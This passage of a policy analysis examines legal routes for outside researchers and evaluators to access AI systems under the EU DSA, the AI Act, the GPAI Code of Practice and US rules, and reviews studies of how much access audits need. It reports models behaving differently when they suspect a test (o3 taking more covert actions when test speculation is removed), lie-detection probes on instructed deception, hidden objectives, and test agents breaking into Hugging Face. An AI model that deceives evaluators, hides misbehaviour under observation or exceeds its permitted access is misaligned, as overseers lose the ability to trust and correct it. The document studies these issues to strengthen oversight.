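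The data catalogues companies have published since November 2025 differ widely. Annabell found that Google and Meta mostly linked to datasets and APIs they already offered, whereas the fashion retailer Zalando listed A/B tests and moderation documents. Zalando's example makes it harder for other companies to argue that such material is too unusual or sensitive even to list. OpenAI's first catalogue will be an early sign of which approach it prefers.

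Meta made a more reasonable objection, that companies should not have to create new data by building new logging tools. The regulation partly supports this by treating the nonexistence of data as a possible reason a company cannot provide it. But a coordinator could still distinguish between recording something new and processing existing records. Counting how many users clicked a link takes some programming but no new logging if the clicks are already logged. If companies could refuse even that, they could block many requests by storing data in an inconvenient form. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) argues for a broad interpretation of the DSA's access provisions as a whole.

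### AlgorithmWatch's request about AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group based in Berlin, tried to use vetted access to study AI before the procedure existed. On February 17, 2024, when the right to such access was originally due to take effect, the group requested data on the use of chatbots before that June's European Parliament elections. The procedure opened 20 months later, long after the vote.

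The group applied again in the first week, this time for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google reading AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains the concern that producing reliable information may stop being a viable business if people read Google's summary and never visit the websites behind it. The group had already joined media organisations in a complaint to Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The complaint called the feature a "Traffic Killer". Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, said in its press release that Google claimed to have assessed the feature's risks but that the details were mysterious.

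Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on September 4, 2026, that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its vetted access for this study. This seems to be a mistake. The group's own accounts describe only an application, and twelve days later, in the talk that Bruns summarised, Katrin Weller said coordinators had not approved any applications. AlgorithmWatch had applied through the German coordinator, which received eight applications by the end of 2025. Applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land, but its figures do not show which ones.

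*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a paper by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which found that Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without measurably improving how users rated their searches. The paper came too late for a September 2025 ruling in which a US judge, because he had no evidence from publishers, declined to let them keep their content out of Google's AI products. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a web crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, to examine when the summaries appear, which sources they use and how faithfully they report them.

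AlgorithmWatch probably still needs Google's data, though a coordinator could reasonably question that. The effect on media pluralism depends on which outlets lose readers. A 40% average loss could be spread evenly across the press, or large newspapers could be losing little while local ones lose almost everything. A crawler can record which links Google displays but not which ones users open, whereas Google's logs could show both for each outlet across the EU. If AlgorithmWatch were applying today, it would do better to ask for that breakdown than for the overall number of visits.

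### A worked request to OpenAI

Suppose a university team wants to know whether ChatGPT favours news publishers that have deals with OpenAI. Lorente and Gardhouse quote OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT search uses outside search providers and content supplied directly by partners. A preference for partners would be a plausible risk to media pluralism, which Article 34 names. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. The team can also avoid the dispute over the chat function by requesting data only on answers for which ChatGPT searched the web.

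The team asks for a random sample of answers given to users in one country for which ChatGPT retrieved at least one page from a list of news sites. The team supplies the list, so OpenAI does not have to label conversations by topic. Nor do the researchers need to read what users wrote, because they can work out the subject from the retrieved articles. They ask for these items:

| Data requested | Purpose | Closest example in recital 13 |
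|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved for each answer, in order | Shows what ChatGPT could have cited | Recommendation data |
| Pages cited, and where in the answer | Shows which outlets users saw | Exposure histories |
| Whether the user opened a cited page | Measures traffic to each outlet | Engagement histories |
| Dated changes to how ChatGPT selects sources | Links shifts in citations to OpenAI's decisions | Moderation changelogs |
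| Results of tests of different citation formats | Shows how design affects clicks | A/B tests |

The changelog is the least secure item, because the recital mentions such records only for moderation.

Next, the team has to show that it needs data from inside the company. Coimisiún na Meán would expect it to consider putting thousands of invented questions to ChatGPT and counting the citations instead. However, outsiders cannot see the pages that ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite. If 35% of the news pages it cites come from partners, this looks like favouritism if partners account for 20% of the pages retrieved, but not if they account for 40%. Invented questions also may not resemble the ones real users ask.

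Even a gap between 20% and 35% wouldn't prove that OpenAI favours its partners. It may receive their full articles but only extracts from other publishers, and a model will make more use of a complete article. To check, the team could compare how often ChatGPT cited a publisher's retrieved pages in the three months before a deal and the three months after it. This comparison would also justify requesting exactly six months of data. Goanta and Iamnitchi's application to study TikTok failed partly because the coordinator found that it didn't adequately justify its time frames.

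OpenAI might reply that it does not have some of the data. For example, it may not store pages that ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite, which would make the most important comparison impossible. The team should therefore also request fallback data in its application, such as the citation and click records around the date of each deal. These records would show whether a publisher's share of citations jumped when it became a partner, but not whether ChatGPT had also begun to retrieve its pages more often.

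OpenAI could also argue that an ordered list of the retrieved pages would reveal how its search works and expose confidential results from its search providers. This objection is serious because a competitor with enough examples could learn a good deal about the ranking. But under the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are grounds for changing how researchers get the data and don't automatically justify refusing it. Coimisiún na Meán could replace exact positions with broad bands, such as the top five results and the next fifteen, or keep the records in a secure processing environment.

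OpenAI would also have to propose an alternative, perhaps weekly totals of retrieved and cited pages for each publisher. The team should not accept these without a breakdown by subject. If partners publish most of the sports coverage and ChatGPT cites more pages in answers about sport, the totals would make it look as if ChatGPT favoured partners, even if it treated every publisher alike within each subject. Totals by subject and ranking band might be enough, and would reveal much less about individual searches.

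The team could also cite the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU competition law that requires Google to share anonymised search data with eligible rivals, including AI chatbots with search functions. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* records a final decision of July 16, 2026, on how Google must do this. The law has a different purpose, and the decision does not bind OpenAI. But if Google can share search data safely with competitors, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that no safeguards would be enough for sharing data with independent academics.

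### Evaluations that the DSA cannot reach

The DSA gives no right to data about most AI models. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, is not a designated search engine, so researchers could use the DSA to study it only where a designated service had built it in. At OpenAI, the right covers only ChatGPT and its related systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test, so Article 40 would have given outsiders no clear claim to the agents' transcripts, even if ChatGPT's designation had already been in force.

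Researchers also cannot use Article 40 to examine a model before release. A designated service must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, but the company makes that assessment itself. Once the feature is in use, researchers can ask for the results of earlier tests, since recital 13 mentions tests conducted before deployment. Those results could reveal that the company launched the feature despite knowing of a problem.

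The weights of a released model are harder to classify. They are numbers stored in files, and the regulation does not say that such files fall outside its meaning of data. But the recital's examples are all records of what a service did, how people used it or how the company ran it. A team would also have to show that it could not study the risk with less access, and OpenAI could argue that releasing the weights would create a significant security vulnerability. A request to download the weights would almost certainly fail. A request to run a few specified measurements on OpenAI's own computers would be less dangerous, but OpenAI would have to produce new results, which Meta's argument about creating data was meant to prevent.

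Tests for dangerous capabilities face the same problem. The DSA treats threats to public security as a systemic risk, so a team could plausibly request records from real use of ChatGPT showing how often its filters blocked questions about biological weapons and how often a harmful answer got through. But the team could not use a right to existing data to obtain a helpful-only version of the model, or the model's answers to questions nobody has asked it yet.

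The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most dangerous AI capabilities. According to The Next Web, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the Act's guidance is "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". If the narrow reading of ChatGPT's designation prevails, a teenager's emotional dependence on the chatbot may therefore fall outside the strictest duties of both laws.

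## Legal duties to admit evaluators to AI models

The EU's AI Act allows far deeper access to AI models than the DSA allows to platforms, but it gives that power to the European Commission. Everyone else mostly has to be invited by the developer. A few rules now require developers to invite someone, although the developer usually chooses whom.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the law as amended to July 2026, lets the office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the AI Act if the documents the office has requested don't provide enough information. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the independent scientific panel that advises it. The Commission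 may appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026, also let the Commission demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, and more if the evaluation needs it.

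The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train the model to answer them well, or start preparing its defence before the evaluators had finished.

Independent researchers can take part only if the Commission appoints them. It can choose them from a standing list that it draws up after an open call or directly from the scientific panel, or hire them through public procurement. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer under evaluation may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the person doesn't meet the criteria.

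The developer can also ask for more time, but the regulation has no equivalent of the DSA's amendment request. Instead, the AI Act protects trade secrets by binding the experts to confidentiality. The developer's best remaining argument is that the access exceeds what the evaluation needs, because the regulation requires the request to be appropriate to its objectives.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, half of what the DSA allows. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement, it can keep the model off the market in the meantime,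 and a developer with a planned launch date may fear that delay more than the fine.

The European Commission's powers to inspect AI models and block their access to the market took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission started with the mildest of its new powers three weeks later, when the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests as less simple than their title suggested. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Brussels had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with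 specific incidents.

The incidents took place over the summer and included the break-in at Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, partly about external evaluation, after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. If the answers are also insufficient, the office will have its first ground for an evaluation under Article 92.

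Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Article 92 doesn't restrict evaluations to any stage of development. But if a court decided that the Act doesn't cover purely internal models, the Commission's power to demand the same access as an employee wouldn't extend to the models that employees use before release.

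### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The European Commission will evaluate a model only occasionally. For routine external testing, the EU relies on the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which shows developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) one way to meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code asks developers to have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own staff, as part of the risk assessment they must complete before putting it on the market.

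The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and sound information security. They must agree to protect any confidential information they receive, and they may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* shows that the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on such criteria, which would make it harder for a developer to present a sympathetic consultant as independent.

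On paper, the Code lets evaluators see a model's internal signals, its written reasoning, relevant training data, past test results and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also asks developers to supply enough computing power and time, and gives 20 working days as suitable for most tests. Anthropic has signed the Code, but less than three months after its publication, the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, much less than the Code suggests. That wasn't necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are only an example, and the Commission could not yet enforce anything.

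#### What counts as "appropriate" access

Most items on the list are qualified by "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Suppose an evaluator wants to examine a model's internal signals to find out whether it is deliberately underperforming on a test, and the developer replies that asking the model ordinary questions is enough. Both can claim to want only what is necessary, and the definition doesn't help much in deciding who is right. Charnock and colleagues have proposed three levels of access to fill this gap, but the Code doesn't incorporate them.

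The Code also names nobody to settle such a dispute during testing. Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report that describes the access it gave, or have the evaluators describe it directly. The office can then object, but by then the evaluators have finished and the developer is about to launch.

#### The two exceptions

A developer can skip external evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must not score more than trivially higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer must also see no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could easily qualify, but a new flagship that is better at biology or hacking should not, at least for those risks.

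The weak point is that nobody outside the company needs to have tested the earlier model used for comparison. It can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it in its report to the AI Office.

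The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model. This exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but it has a loophole because it doesn't require the developer to offer terms that a serious evaluator could accept. A developer that demanded a veto over publication might attract no applicants and still appear to have made a genuine search.

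#### Free access after release

Another part of the Code is closer to the access rules for platform researchers. After a release, developers must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also publish their criteria for selecting applicants. A university team could therefore apply for a helpful-only model, which it could not obtain through a DSA request.

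But the team would apply to the company, as researchers do for public data under the DSA, and approval could be just as uneven. The Code sets no deadline for the company's answer and provides no appeal to a public authority. Two or three evaluators might count as an adequate number. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

The Code binds only those who sign it. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which is not on the list, must still meet the AI Act's duties but can choose how to show that it does, so an evaluator cannot hold it to the 20 days or the free access. Even an evaluator rejected by a signatory can only complain. The Commission is responsible for enforcement and would have to argue that the company had failed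 to comply with the Act itself.

The AI Office is considering a more ambitious approach called "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. It will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The office is asking experts what such evaluators should see and how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work, two questions that the word "appropriate" left open in 2025.

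### Disclosure and audits in US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious safety incidents to the state.

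California and New York do not require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a mandatory independent audit among the features that distinguish Illinois's law. The three laws share a template based on disclosure. Illinois, for instance, requires large developers to publish how much third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. That disclosure might embarrass the company and prompt questions from customers or insurers, but it gives evaluators no right of access.

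New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but the amended law does not require audits.

#### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days to meet this requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law sets standards for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The law also regulates the auditor's access and reporting (BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*), so a developer can't give the auditor only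 a summary.

As the NYU centre points out, the audit tests whether a company complies with its own standards. This is the audit's main limitation. If a developer's framework promises to test each model's knowledge of dangerous biology with a multiple-choice quiz, the auditor can establish that the company ran the quiz and recorded the scores honestly. But the auditor could give the company full marks without asking whether a quiz can reveal that a model would help someone grow a pathogen. An evaluator would need access to the model to answer that question, while an audit of this kind mostly needs records.

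An annual audit also comes too late to inform most releases. If a company replaced its models as quickly as Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4, one audit would cover nearly three generations of a model. The audit could still reveal whether a company habitually breaks its promises, which no outsider can now verify.

Some developers will be exempt from Illinois's audit requirement because it depends on revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could train a model as dangerous as any of its rivals' without having to undergo an audit.

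Penalties are low by European standards. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists them as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, so a researcher who believes a company misled its auditor can inform the state but can't sue under either law. MS Law Group notes that Illinois also lets developers comply through equivalent federal standards, if any emerge.

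### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposal

The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the commitments as voluntary. On December 3, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

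This deadline is a year earlier than the one in Illinois, and it applies to Meta, which has stayed out of the European code. But minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. The Accord is not law, so a company that later turned its auditor away would only be breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might treat a broken public commitment as deception, but that would be an indirect way to secure an auditor's access.

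Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training, but none of these measures is law.

The most useful part of Amodei's proposal for evaluators may be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sixty days is about 43 working days, more than twice the period in the Code of Practice. The wait would also come before the company uses a powerful model internally, a stage that most rules about releases don't cover. Evaluators would benefit only if the law gave them access at the start of the wait rather than near its end.

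David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already gives METR's staff the same system access as employees, so a duty to admit evaluators would be easier for it to meet than for a competitor that has to build the arrangements from nothing. Anthropic's arrangement also weakens any claim by other large developers that such access is impossible.

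### Testing without permission

Researchers can test a released model without an invitation by opening an account. For years, AI companies encouraged some of this testing through voluntary programmes. *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models*, a 2024 report for Mozilla by the data rights consultancy AWO, found that these programmes mainly offered free or subsidised use of a model's API. This lowers the cost of querying a model but doesn't let researchers examine its internal workings, and the company decides who gets the help.

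Researchers who work outside these programmes may break a company's terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five had rules against abusing the platform, which often covered attempts to get past a model's safeguards, as safety testers try to do. Anthropic and OpenAI also forbade using their models to develop weapons. Testing whether a chatbot refuses to give a nerve agent recipe could appear to break this rule, because the tester sends the same message as someone who wants the recipe.

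Other clauses affect research unrelated to attacks. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, a common method in social science. OpenAI required its approval for work with national security purposes, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to request it. They conclude that independent work on breaking safeguards would be prohibited, even though outsiders need to do it. They examined the wording of the terms, not how companies apply them, so they can't show how many researchers have lost their accounts, though an unclear rule can still deter a cautious university.

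In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Because a company can still end a project by closing an account, Longpre and colleagues also asked for a technical safe harbour against suspensions. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a trusted third party such as a university could vouch for applicants, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people whose accounts had been closed.

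A safe harbour would protect testing of the public product with its safeguards in place, but it would give no new access, so the weights, internal records and unreleased models would stay closed. No authority would have to approve each project, so a tester who noticed something alarming could investigate it the same day instead of waiting months for a coordinator.

The European Code of Practice is the clearest adoption of the idea so far. Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their tests or publications. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days.

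This promise appears in the passage on evaluators whom the company has selected for free access, so it seems to protect them and not unselected evaluators with ordinary accounts, whom Longpre and colleagues mainly had in mind. The whistleblower protections in the American state laws don't fill this gap because they are for employees. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues were still calling for a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms that would expressly permit genuine research with ethical oversight. Companies could easily adopt or withdraw such an addendum.

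### How these rules compare with Article 40

Of these instruments, only Article 40 of the DSA gives independent researchers a legal right to non-public material, though the right is still unproven and covers few AI services. The Code of Practice lets researchers apply for access to released models, but they have no claim against a company that refuses.

Under the remaining instruments, either the Commission or the developer chooses who gets access. Article 92 of the AI Act gives access to the Commission's staff and the experts it appoints. The Illinois law, the White House Accord and the Code's rules on testing before release rely on evaluators or auditors whom the developer hires.

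| Instrument | Who gets access | What they can examine | Who decides | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Existing non-public data from designated services | Coordinator | Fine of up to 6% of annual revenue |
| AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office and experts appointed by the Commission | Potentially everything employees can use, including weights | Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
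| Code of Practice, before release | Evaluators chosen by the developer | "Appropriate" access to the model and information about it | Developer, subject to review by the AI Office | Possible action by the Commission under the AI Act |
| Code of Practice, after release | Evaluators whose applications the developer accepts | Released model, its reasoning and its least restricted version | Developer | Possible action by the Commission under the AI Act |
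| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Published documents only | Developer | No duty to admit anyone |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer | Evidence that the developer follows its own framework | Developer, within rules on competence and conflicts | Penalty of $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by the developer | Standards for internal controls due January 31, 2027 | Developer | No penalty in the Accord, which is voluntary |

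## How much access an AI evaluation needs

Under the DSA, researchers may receive only data that is necessary for their study and proportionate to its purpose. These conditions are fairly easy to apply to a dataset. A team studying which news outlets ChatGPT cites doesn't need users' names, so the coordinator can leave out that column. For a model, a given level of access would be necessary if the evaluator couldn't get an equally reliable answer with less. It would be proportionate if the extra reliability justified the extra risk to the company's secrets and security.

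To answer either question well, someone must know how much worse the evaluation would be with less access. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in experiments published in November 2026.

### Simulated auditors and three tasks

The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was (a proxy for computing power). For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times, varying the data and the random starting point, and measured how well it did.

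A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers that the inner ("hidden") layers produce are called activations. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added a raw score or log-probabilities, and higher levels added activations, starting with the hidden layer nearest the output.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of men's loan applications and 50% of women's, the gap is 10 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories, here yes or no) on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers at a time. For all but the smallest probes, more answers cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's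 internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

This makes sense because a fairness gap depends only on a model's outputs. An auditor could estimate it without a probe, by counting approvals. With 50 applications from each group and approval rates near 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap in the loan example. With 1,250 from each group, the standard error falls to 2 points. A company that gives a fairness auditor access to its model's activations but allows only 100 queries is therefore offering the wrong kind of access.

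The second task was to catch a company that returns the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor sent. To make this hard to spot, the researchers substituted a similar query for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They used another 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries for each. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

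A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69, though this includes probes trained on a single query per model. Additional queries helped little beyond about 100.

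For this task, more queries cannot make up for a lack of access. But the simulated company cheated in a simple way, by handing over genuine activations for the wrong input. A company willing to falsify answers might also falsify activations, and Goyal and colleagues argue only that this would be harder.

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. For each model, the researchers used 5,010 to 5,432 existing transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had instructions, withheld from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The researchers trained the probe on 100 to 3,000 transcripts to detect whether the reply was a lie.

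### Trading access for data

The table shows the average AUROC for lie detection across the four models, using the largest probe. Each column includes the access in the columns to its left.

| Transcripts | Reply text only | Plus log-probabilities | Plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.924 |
| 560 | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.965 |
| 1,800 | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.978 |
| 3,000 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 |

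Goyal and colleagues use such results to draw level curves, which join combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. An auditor with 1,800 transcripts and only the reply text scores 0.850, and one with 560 transcripts and log-probabilities scores 0.847, so both are on roughly the same curve. A company that wanted to keep its log-probabilities secret could instead offer about three times as many transcripts, with almost no loss in audit quality.

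More transcripts do not fully make up for a lack of access to a hidden layer. An auditor with log-probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scores 0.904, while an auditor with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts scores 0.924. When both have 3,000 transcripts, the auditor without the hidden layer would rate the honest reply as more suspicious in about 10% of pairs, compared with about 2% for the auditor with it.

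One hidden layer was nearly enough, however. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Before giving the layer's activations to the probe, the researchers averaged them over the reply and compressed several thousand numbers into 256. Giving a simpler statistical model the uncompressed layer raised its score by no more than 0.023. A company could therefore compress the activations itself and keep the layer's width secret, but the evaluator would have to trust the company's calculation.

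The number of transcripts needed to make up for not seeing a hidden layer also varies between models. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities (0.883) were better than 100 transcripts with a hidden layer (0.849). For Qwen, the transcripts with a hidden layer were much better (0.983 compared with 0.884). A regulator that generalized from tests on one model could badly underestimate what evaluators need for another.

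### Limits of the experiments

The scores in the table come from probes tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. The researchers also tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

In one of these tests, a user with harmful intentions asked a multiple-choice question and the model lied by picking an option other than its usual answer. For Llama, probes with log-probabilities scored 0.57, but probes with full access scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The full-access probes had probably learned the peculiarities of lying on instruction. Evaluators who suspect a model of deception will rarely have thousands of labelled examples of that particular deception, so the lower scores better indicate what they can expect.

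The results for fairness and cheating come from tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The simulated auditors had an advantage because they trained on more than a thousand similar models for which the researchers knew the right answer. But a human auditor can follow up on a strange reply, which the probes could not do, and a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same access.

The method may prove more useful than the numbers. Measuring what an evaluator would lose with less access requires full access to the model, which normally only the developer has. But the EU's AI Office can also demand full access, so it could run such experiments on current models and publish the level curves. Evaluators and companies could then base their negotiations over access on those measurements.

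### The auditing game

The experiments didn't test access beyond activations, so they don't show when an evaluator needs a model's weights or training data. The 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues doesn't show this either, because the team that found the hidden objective had access to both and the team that failed had neither.

To separate the effect of the training data from that of the weights, the organisers would have needed another team with the data but not the weights. The distinction matters because a company could let evaluators search its training data without giving them the model. If that search were enough, a request for the weights would fail the necessity test. Differences in skill or luck between teams could also explain part of the result.

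Other evidence for deep access is weaker. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which deception detectors with white-box access only slightly outperformed those with black-box access.

### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) starts its argument from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, worries that a deceptive model could behave well in the test and badly after release.

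Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, to examine whether suspecting a test changed its behavior. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test could therefore have made o3 look much safer than it was.

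A model's written output doesn't always show when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

At a minimum, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning, its activations, and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). If a company can suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated for its own tests, evaluators should be able to do the same.

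The two sets of findings support requests for different kinds of access. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning but not seeing its activations, so a company could let evaluators repeat it without giving them white-box access. The case for access to activations rests more on Anthropic's results. It also depends on detectors working outside the conditions in which researchers developed them, which the lie detectors mostly failed to do. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it would be one of the evaluators receiving access.

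Apollo's most practical proposal is parity. If a company's own staff used a form of access to evaluate a model, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show they don't need it. Under the DSA, researchers have to prove they need data they have never seen. Parity would shift the burden of proof to the company, which knows what the access revealed. But a company with poor internal testing would have to give outsiders very little access, and might even skip a useful method to avoid sharing it.

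Testing only the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, and they depend partly on how well the company monitors it. To assess those risks, evaluators need access to the company's records and staff as well as the model.

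In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the group sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

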